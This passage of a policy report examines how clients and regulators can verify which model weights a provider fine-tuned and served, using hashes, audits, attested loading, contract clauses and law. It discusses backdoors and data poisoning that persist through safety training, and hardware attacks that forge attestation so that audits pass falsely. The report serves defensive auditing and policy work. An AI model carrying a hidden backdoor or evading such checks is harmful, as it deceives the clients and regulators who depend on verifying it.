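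The bank can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) cites Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), who altered a model's weights so that a backdoor survived later fine-tuning. It also cites Hubinger and colleagues (2024), whose trigger-dependent behaviours persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Both groups planted their backdoors deliberately, so accidental flaws may be less durable.

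The hash also does not show what data the base model was trained on. The developer may have used pirated books, or questions from the tests that the bank relied on when choosing the model. Liu and Sharma's batch hashes could help determine whether a training run used a particular document, but only if the developer stored them during that run.

For a new base model, the best remedy is to move the trusted starting point earlier. The developer can commit to the training data, the training record and any parent model, so that an auditor can examine how the base model was made. Chang and colleagues describe a "model bill of materials", which lists a model's parent checkpoints, major datasets, teacher models and other components. If the provider signs this list together with the hash, it can't change the list later, though it could omit something from the start.

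For an existing model, an independent laboratory could examine the weights in confidence and publish its findings alongside the hash. It might find a backdoor, but no known test can prove that a large model has none. The bank should therefore also limit the damage a backdoor could do. For example, a separate program could verify each customer's identity before the model gets access to an account.

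### Bad examples in the client's own data

In AFTUNE, the client hashes its own data, so an audit can detect only changes made after that point. Suppose someone poisons 1,401 of the bank's 100,000 examples. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) used that number in an experiment on persistent backdoors, and Jin and colleagues use it to calculate a detection rate. If the provider poisoned them after the bank hashed the data, checking 10% of the input blocks, with 4 steps per block, would catch it about 90% of the time. But if the contractor who wrote the examples poisoned them before the bank hashed the data, even checking every block would find nothing wrong, because the provider trained on exactly the data it received.

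Honest mistakes pass the audit in the same way. If the bank's staff label some fraudulent transfers as genuine, the provider will train the model on those wrong labels, and the audit will confirm only that it used the data it was given. The data may also be unlawful, for example if the bank includes recorded calls without the customers' permission. A regulator could then use the training record as evidence against the bank, but only if it can see the examples as well as their hashes.

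The client has to look for these problems before it hashes the data. Reading a random sample usually catches common mistakes but often misses rare ones. If 100 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one. A sample of 3,000 raises the chance to 95%, but the reader still has to recognize the example as harmful, which is difficult if the trigger is an ordinary phrase.

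The bank can also have each supplier sign its examples and record who supplied what. If the model later misbehaves, the bank can remove one supplier's examples and retrain from the same base model with the same settings. If the problem disappears, that supplier's data probably caused it. The commitments make this comparison more reliable by ruling out a change of base model or settings between the two runs.

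### A client and provider working together

A regulator that relies on the client for the hashes and the choice of blocks has little protection if the client and provider cooperate.

Suppose the law forbids the bank to train a lending model on customers' ethnicity. The bank and the provider run the audited job on permitted data. They then run a second, unrecorded job on data that includes ethnicity, and deploy the resulting model. The regulator can replay every block of the first run and find nothing wrong, because that run was recorded accurately and used only permitted data.

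The regulator has to connect the audited run to the lending decisions. It should get the final hashes during the run, directly from the provider or from a public log, and later check answers against them. It can't rely on its own test requests, because the provider could recognize them and send them to the audited model. A random sample of the bank's actual loan decisions would be better.

The bank might hide suspicious decisions, so the regulator should draw its sample from records that the bank can't easily shorten, such as its accounts of loans granted and its correspondence with rejected applicants. Attested loading is more convenient for a service that customers use directly, because each customer's software can compare the signed root with the published one.

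Neither method would detect a model that the bank consults in secret while an employee enters its decisions as their own. To rule that out, the regulator would have to account for all the computing power available to the bank and the provider, a much larger task than auditing one service.

### Prompts, filters and tools

The answer a customer gets depends on more than the model's weights. Most services put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each request. Many also use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the request. Chang and colleagues point out that changing either can alter a model's behaviour without changing where its weights came from.

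Suppose the provider adds an instruction to recommend a partner's credit card. The weights still match the final hashes, and the replay of every layer passes, because the model computed its answer from those weights. The bank would notice the added instruction only if it knew exactly what text should have entered the first layer. The table gives similar examples for other parts of the service.

| Part | What could go wrong | What the provider could commit to |
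|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A hidden instruction promotes a partner's credit card | The hash of each version, with a random number mixed in |
| Retrieval | The search returns last year's fees | A Merkle root of the documents, renewed at every update |
| Routing | The service sends short questions to a cheaper model | The routing program's hash, and the identity of the model behind each answer |
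| Filter | The service removes any mention of the complaints procedure | The filter's hash, and the answer before and after filtering |
| Tools | The account lookup returns the wrong balance | The hash of every tool request and result |

The provider could combine these values into a receipt for each answer:

$$R = H(r \,\|\, h_{\text{model}} \,\|\, h_{\text{prompt}} \,\|\, h_{\text{documents}} \,\|\, h_{\text{routing}} \,\|\, h_{\text{filter}} \,\|\, h_{\text{tools}} \,\|\, h_{\text{answer}})$$

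Here $r$ is a random number, as in any hiding commitment. A million receipts take up only 32 megabytes, though the provider must also keep the underlying values. If the bank disputes an answer, the provider opens the receipt to the bank, or inside a TEE if the contents are secret.

The receipt only commits the provider to one version of what happened. Attested serving software could create the receipt itself, which would give the bank evidence that this version is true. Even then, the bank would know only that the account lookup returned a balance of $500. To find out whether that balance was correct, it would have to check its own ledger.

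A contract shouldn't freeze all these parts. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organizations to keep filters and other controls that they can update quickly, because retraining a model may take too long when a new threat appears. The provider should be free to change a filter within minutes, as long as it records the new version and the time of the change.

### Attacks on the TEE

Jin and colleagues exclude attacks on TEEs from their analysis. This matters because the TEE sits in the provider's own data centre. If the provider can forge an attestation report, it can replace the checking program with one that passes every block. Checking all 23,440 blocks of the example job would then be no more informative than checking one.

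Researchers have demonstrated several physical attacks on current server chips. In 2025, KU Leuven described Battering RAM, which extracted sensitive data from protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, which works on servers with newer DDR5 memory. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract cryptographic keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. An attacker can also use the stolen keys to undermine the protection on NVIDIA's GPUs, so that a workload appears to run in a TEE when it does not.

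De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) showed in *DDRop* that an attacker who controls a server's software and has had brief physical access can forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. SC Media reports in *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* that the effect on AMD's chips is more limited. Jin and colleagues ran their checks on Intel's SGX and TDX, and DDRop affects the server versions of both.

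The manufacturers regard most of these attacks as outside what their products promise to prevent. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP doesn't cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD sometimes addresses physical attacks anyway. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says that it released updates against a different physical attack in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

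Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a client worried about remote hackers or other customers of the same cloud, but much less for an audit of the provider, which owns the servers and can open them at any time. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as other ways for an attacker to get physical access, so an honest provider's servers are also at risk.

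Some attacks need only software, not physical access. Tom's Hardware reports that one of these, called Fabricked, lets a malicious cloud host read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP and forge attestation reports. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with new firmware, so the contract should require the provider to keep the firmware up to date.

A weakness in the connection can be just as serious. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a client verified a genuine server but an attacker redirected its connection to another machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A bank that relies on attested loading could therefore verify the right model but still send its customers' questions to a different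 one. Replaying some of the answers as well would help detect this.

The best remedy for physical attacks is to run the checks on machines that the provider can't open alone. The provider could send the encrypted weights and records to a neutral site, where neither side may touch the machines unsupervised. But whoever runs the site could use the same attacks to steal the weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a system that releases the decryption key only after attestation, but it notes that a valid signature doesn't rule out that an attacker has already extracted the signing key.

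Using chips from two manufacturers is a weaker remedy because TEE.fail worked against both Intel and AMD chips. VeriLoRA proofs would avoid the problem for a LoRA run.

If someone discovers a flaw after an AFTUNE audit, the client can repeat the audit on better hardware, provided that the stored records still exist, because they must still match the hashes that the client received during training. Attested loading doesn't allow this because it leaves no record of the calculations behind past answers.

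### Comparing weights to test a claimed origin

A provider may say that it trained its base model from scratch when it started from someone else's. A client can't tell from the published hash whether this happened once further training has changed the weights. In April 2026, the networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that estimates whether two models share an origin. Cisco cites Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, as an example of why a client might want to know.

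The kit can compare the models' general structure first, but many unrelated models have the same design. It therefore also compares five features of the weights. Two concern the numbers that represent each token, and the others concern the small normalization layers, the distribution of large and small weights across the model's depth, and the weights themselves. For the last comparison, it treats matching groups of weights as long vectors $u$ and $v$ and calculates

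$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|_2\,\|v\|_2}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two unrelated 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with random entries centred on zero, it is typically about 1/4,096, or 0.0002. If fine-tuning changes a matrix by 1% of its size in a random direction, the similarity between the original and the changed matrix is about 0.99995. A descendant is therefore easy to distinguish from an independently trained model.

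Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4%, with four pairs misclassified. The reported precision of 98.1% and recall of 94.6% imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. The kit recognized every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed version. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one with layers half as wide.

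The kit needs the weights because these features can't be calculated from a model's written answers. For a proprietary model, a TEE could load the weights, confirm that they match the published hash, run the kit and report only the score. This looks feasible because the kit runs on an ordinary processor and comes with data on about 150 known base models, but the kit would still need adapting to the TEE's limited memory.

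An alternative is to compare how models behave. Chang and colleagues tested both approaches on Nemotron, a family of NVIDIA models that started from several base models. For each Nemotron model, they counted how many of the most similar models in a large catalogue belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. They used the nearest 15 models for the weight comparison and the nearest 100 for a behavioural method from the company VAIL.

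| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share by weights | Qwen share by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the groups in the expected order. Models with NVIDIA's own base weights behaved somewhat like Qwen even though their weights were no closer to Qwen's than the catalogue average, perhaps because NVIDIA trained them on text written by Qwen models. The study can't confirm this. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. At least one model with a Qwen base had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours by behaviour, so a single result is weak evidence.

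An auditor using VAIL's method would still need the provider's cooperation, because the method uses the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, and hosted services usually return few or none of them.

Even with a reliable match, the bank wouldn't know whether a model is clean. A copy with a backdoor in 0.02% of its parameters would probably score almost the same as the original. A low score doesn't rule out a backdoor either. Chang and colleagues note that a backdoor can pass from one model to another through distillation, and the kit made some of its errors in cases of extreme distillation. The kit is most useful for identifying which earlier models an auditor should investigate.

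### Identity and safety

A matching hash can't show that the model is safe, because any backdoor in the original is also in every identical copy.

Knowing a model's identity still makes safety tests more useful. If a laboratory tests a base model and publishes the results with the model's hash, the bank can confirm that the results apply to its own base model. They don't automatically apply to the bank's tuned version, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. The bank has to test that version separately, with the system prompt, filters and tools it will deploy, and record the results with the final hashes.

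If someone finds a backdoor in the base model years later, each client can use the same records to look up the hash of its starting weights and find out within minutes whether its model came from the corrupted one.

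## Turning the commitment into a requirement

Clients can trace their models years later only if the provider published the base model's hash in time and somebody kept the records. Few providers will publish the hash and keep records unless a contract, a procurement rule or a law obliges them. As of October 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor the new AI laws of Illinois and California require a developer to publish a hash of its weights. These laws require documents, and the Illinois law also requires audits.

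### What current law asks for

The EU AI Act's *Article 53*, in force since August 2025, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it on request to the AI Office, the EU's supervisor for such models. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the law as amended up to July 27, 2026, still requires this documentation. DATUREX's *Annex XI* reproduces the documentation's minimum contents, which start with a general description of the model. That description covers the model's tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, formats and licence, but not a hash.

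Hashes do appear in the documentation form included in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Participation in the code is optional, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*. In the copy of the form that IBF Solutions hosts, a field called "Model authenticity" is for evidence of the model's origin, where available, such as a secure hash if the provider distributes the model's files or the URL if it runs the model as a service. The provider of a proprietary hosted model can enter a URL, which shows where to send requests but not which weights process them. The form marks this field for two of its three kinds of recipient, apparently the AI Office and national authorities but not the companies that build on the model.

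Illinois goes further on audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers must publish a transparency report with every new or substantially modified model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. From 2028, those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The Act mentions weights in connection with theft and tampering, but it doesn't require a hash or evidence that the deployed model is the one the developer assessed.

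California's two laws, both final since September 9, 2026, cover auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires anyone who audits AI controls that state law requires to register with the state from 2029. *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. SB 813 expressly leaves companies free not to hire one, and neither law requires a hash.

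### Who publishes the hash, and when

If the same company develops the model and runs the fine-tuning service, it publishes the hash. If a cloud host offers another company's model, the developer should publish and sign the hash, because a host that had altered the weights could publish the hash of the altered version. The host must then show through a TEE that each run began from weights with the developer's hash. Jin and colleagues assume a single provider in both roles, so a contract with two companies has to add this division of duties. They also suggest that the provider sign the hashes it sends during training. With two companies, the host should sign them.

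The hash has to be public before the provider knows who the client is, so a law could set a minimum wait, such as 30 days, between the hash's entry in a public log and the first fine-tuning job on that version of the base model. In a public tender, the buyer should accept only versions whose hashes were in the log before the tender notice appeared.

The duty should cover every version that a client can start a job from, and any change to the bytes should count as a new version. Illinois's threshold of substantial modification suits a report about risks, but it is too high for a hash, because one of the backdoors described earlier changed only about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

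### Who may demand an audit

The client should not have to give a reason for an audit, because it can't see the misconduct that would justify one. It should be free to run the checks itself or appoint someone else. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. The Act bars them from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. For fine-tuning, the client or a regulator should choose the auditor, and the auditor should choose the blocks. Two rules in AB 1405 are worth copying. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

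A regulator needs its own right to audit, since the client and the provider may be working together.

Clients in the EU may need an audit for their own compliance. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become a provider under the AI Act, though only for its modifications. Such a company may then have to document training that ran on the host's machines, and without an audit it can only rely on what the host told it.

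### How long to keep the records, and who pays

Existing retention rules cover audit reports and the evidence behind them, but not training traces. Large developers in Illinois must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, and California's registered auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years. If the client used the model for two years, keeping the full trace of the example job for the Illinois period would take 84 months of storage at about $600 a month. That comes to $50,400, roughly a hundred times the estimated price of replaying every block.

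It makes more sense to keep the bulky files briefly and the small ones for longer. These periods are suggestions:

| Record | How long | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, gradients and checkpoints | 90 days after delivery of the tuned model, or until the end of any audit begun by then | Provider |
| Hashes, settings, random seed and software versions | While the client uses the model, plus five years | Provider and client |
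| Base weights and final weights | The same period, even if the provider retires the model | Provider |
| Training data | The same period | Client |

For the example job, 90 days of full storage would cost about $1,800. If an incident happens later, the provider can try to repeat the run from the remaining records, but this is less dependable than using the stored trace because the hashes have to match exactly. A bank that expects late disputes could pay for longer storage.

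The provider should advertise one price for an auditable job, with recording and 90 days of storage included, so that clients can compare offers. The client should pay for TEE time and extra storage at cost. Without this limit, a provider could grant the right to audit and then charge too much for clients to use it. If a check fails, the provider should refund the client's audit costs.

### Keeping the data and the weights secret

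Both sides of an AFTUNE audit have reason to inspect the checking program that runs inside the TEE. A faulty or malicious program could leak weights to the client, or skip the comparisons and pass every block.

To answer some questions, a person has to look at secret material, such as the examples that a provider mixes into the client's data. Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on the developer's premises. A contract can allow the same restrictions as long as the auditor still chooses what to examine and leaves with the signed results.

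The provider should treat the stored activations as the client's data, because anyone with the weights may be able to reconstruct text from the activations. It should use them only for the audit and delete them when the retention period ends.

Illinois developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, and a developer might claim that a hash is a trade secret. A law should therefore require developers to publish at least one hash of the whole model, but let them reserve the more revealing list of tensor hashes for auditors. If a regulator will hold training data or other audit records, the law should exempt those records from public-records requests, as Illinois already does for auditors' working papers that reach the state.

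### A failed check or a refusal

Rounding can't explain a wrong hash, but the provider may have loaded the wrong file, so it should get a few days to supply the right one. If it doesn't, the run fails. A numerical error above the tolerance could also come from a fault in the machine that did the check, so the auditor should repeat the block on a second machine. If the error remains, the provider should retrain the model at its own expense or refund the client, whether the cause was fraud or a broken GPU, because the client did not get the agreed run.

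During a dispute, the provider must keep all its records, and the client may stop using the model without penalty. If the problem is in the base model, the provider should also warn every other client that started from the same version.

Refusals and missed deadlines should count as failed checks, just as missing files do.

Public fines are a weak substitute for these remedies. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can sue. If a law on hashes copied the first figure and violations had a 1% chance of being detected, the fine would deter only a provider that stood to gain less than about $10,000.

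### A minimal clause

The following wording is this report's own draft, not a quotation from any law or contract. A lawyer would have to adapt it, and the time periods are suggestions.

> 1. The Provider shall start the fine-tuning from the base model version whose hash the model's developer has signed and entered in [public log] as entry [number]. The entry must predate the Client's tender notice or first contact with the Provider, whichever came first.
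> 2. Before training starts, both parties shall sign the hashes of the training data and settings and agree on the block size and numerical tolerance.
> 3. The Provider shall send the Client signed hashes of the training states listed in Schedule A as training proceeds, and keep the underlying records for 90 days after delivering the model.
> 4. Once the Client has received all the hashes, and until the 90 days end, the Client or its chosen auditor may select any part of the run for checking. The Provider shall complete the check within 10 working days, in a trusted execution environment running a program both parties have approved.
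> 5. The Provider shall answer the Client's requests only with the model whose final hashes it sent under paragraph 3, and give the Client evidence of this in the form set out in Schedule B.
> 6. Each party shall use the other's confidential material only for the fine-tuning, the service and their audit.
> 7. The Provider commits a material breach if it refuses a check, loses a record, misses a deadline in paragraph 4, or fails to correct a mismatch within 5 working days. The Client may then end the contract, and the Provider shall refund its fees and audit costs.

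Schedule B needs the most care. For a service that answers in bfloat16, the parties could agree on attested loading or on float32 for specified requests.

A law could start with this sentence, whose wording is again this report's own: "Anyone who offers to fine-tune a model whose weights the customer cannot inspect shall ensure that the model's developer has published a signed hash of each version offered, at least 30 days before the first job that uses it."

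### TRACE and the Weight Custody Manifest

Schedule B also has to specify a format for the evidence. Two open specifications could help with attestation, but OPAQUE leads both, and it sells confidential computing, the kind of protected hardware environment they depend on.

OPAQUE (2026) presents TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence) as a portable record of a running AI workload. It contains evidence of which software ran, which policies governed it, how sensitive the data were and which tools an AI agent called. TRACE combines existing standards for attestation, software origin and transparency so that customers can compare records from different clouds. A provider could issue these records as receipts with its answers, but a fine-tuning audit would still need a way to record the hashes of successive training states. The Linux Foundation will govern TRACE, and the Coalition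 for Secure AI hosts the technical work. AMD, Intel and Microsoft are among the founding collaborators, though an OPAQUE executive leads the project. OPAQUE reports 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, which is weak evidence that anyone relies on TRACE in contracts.

The Weight Custody Manifest protects the owner of the weights. As Help Net Security describes it, the developer encrypts the weights and signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt them. The process then works as follows:

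1. The protected program asks a key broker for a single-use challenge.
2. The hardware signs a report that ties the challenge to a measurement of the program and to an encryption key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures and whether anyone has revoked them.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can use it.

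A developer could use this to let a cloud host, or a neutral audit site, run its model without handing over readable weights. But the developer can also withdraw access later, which could block an audit, so the contract should forbid withdrawal until the retention period ends.

The specification is still a developer preview. Its 91 public tests use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs, so passing them shows only that the protocol's logic works. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. For now, a contract or law should specify the required evidence and allow any published format that contains it.

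### Naming the tested model in a safety case

A safety case is a developer's documented argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use, with test results as evidence. If it identifies the model only by its commercial name, the developer can later change the weights behind that name. A safety case could instead give the hash of the tested weights, so that outsiders could compare it with the hash of the model in service. Aguirre and Millet similarly argued in 2024 that users need a verifiable way to identify the model they are using, together with its evaluation results.

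Two matching hashes on a website prove little, because the developer could have written both. The evaluators should run their tests on a machine that loads the weights under attestation. A TEE can then sign the hash together with the test inputs and complete transcripts, so that nobody can remove bad results without detection. Attested loading can also supply the second hash, that of the model in service.

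The developer could also deposit an encrypted copy of the tested weights with a third party and agree in advance when to open it, for example once public models have overtaken the tested model in every dangerous capability the safety case covers. Researchers could then hash the copy and repeat the tests. Until then, the deposit gives thieves another target.

The laws of Illinois and California contain convenient places for this hash. Large developers in Illinois must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", and these summaries could easily include the 32-byte hash. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to report material gaps in their evidence and access. An auditor who could not confirm that the deployed model was the one tested should arguably disclose this, at least if the question fell within the scope of the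 audit.

### Whether the law should require it

The best reason for a legal duty is that a client can negotiate an audit but can't negotiate for a hash published before it met the provider. A general duty would ensure that the provider has already published the hash when the client arrives. It would also be a small burden, since hashing a model of the sizes discussed earlier takes minutes at most.

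Aguirre and Millet add that transparency laws depend on trusting the provider's claims, which makes many of their requirements hard to enforce. A hash would give regulators something they could test. Honest providers would also benefit. Jin and colleagues point out that a provider of proprietary models currently cannot prove that it did the work it was paid for.

Supporters of AB 1405 made a similar case for AI audits in general. At a hearing covered by Citizen Portal, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to the audited financial statements that businesses depend on. Speaking for the opponents, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce replied that AI auditing lacks objective standards, and that a registry without such standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust".

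Bennett's objection applies to hash-based audits too. There is no agreed tolerance for replaying a training run, and Aguirre and Millet acknowledged that no third party had audited AICert, their prototype for certifying fine-tuning. Customers might also mistake a verified hash for a certificate of safety. A law could reduce that misunderstanding by requiring a plain notice beside each hash, stating that the hash identifies the model but does not certify that it is safe. The standards would still be missing, which is a good reason to delay a general duty to audit. Publishing hashes need not wait, because two people can compare them without judging tolerances.

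The objection about cost also depends on what the law requires. If providers had to record every run, training would take 11–36% longer on the evidence so far, and clients would pay to store traces that most would never check. A better rule would require providers to publish a hash of every hosted model that clients can fine-tune, but to record a run only when the client orders it. The law could also require public bodies to order recording for high-stakes uses, such as decisions about benefits.

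Frequent updates make the waiting period a nuisance. A provider that changes its base model every week can easily publish 52 hashes a year, but a 30-day wait would keep its fine-tuning clients on old versions, perhaps some with a known security flaw. The wait should therefore apply only to fine-tuning, not to ordinary use, and a client should be able to waive it in writing for an urgent fix.

Small providers may ask for an exemption like the one in Illinois, where the heavier duties apply only to large developers. Those thresholds address catastrophic risks and would leave out much of the fine-tuning market. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 14-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes

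$$6 \times 14\times10^{9} \times 20\times10^{12} \approx 1.7\times10^{24}$$

operations, less than 2% of the Illinois threshold. The client of such a model is no better able to see its weights, and a small host has less reputation to lose by cheating. Publishing a hash is cheap enough to require of everyone. Recording is harder for a small company, which may have to rent both storage and protected hardware, so a law could let it decline orders for auditable jobs as long as it tells clients before they sign.
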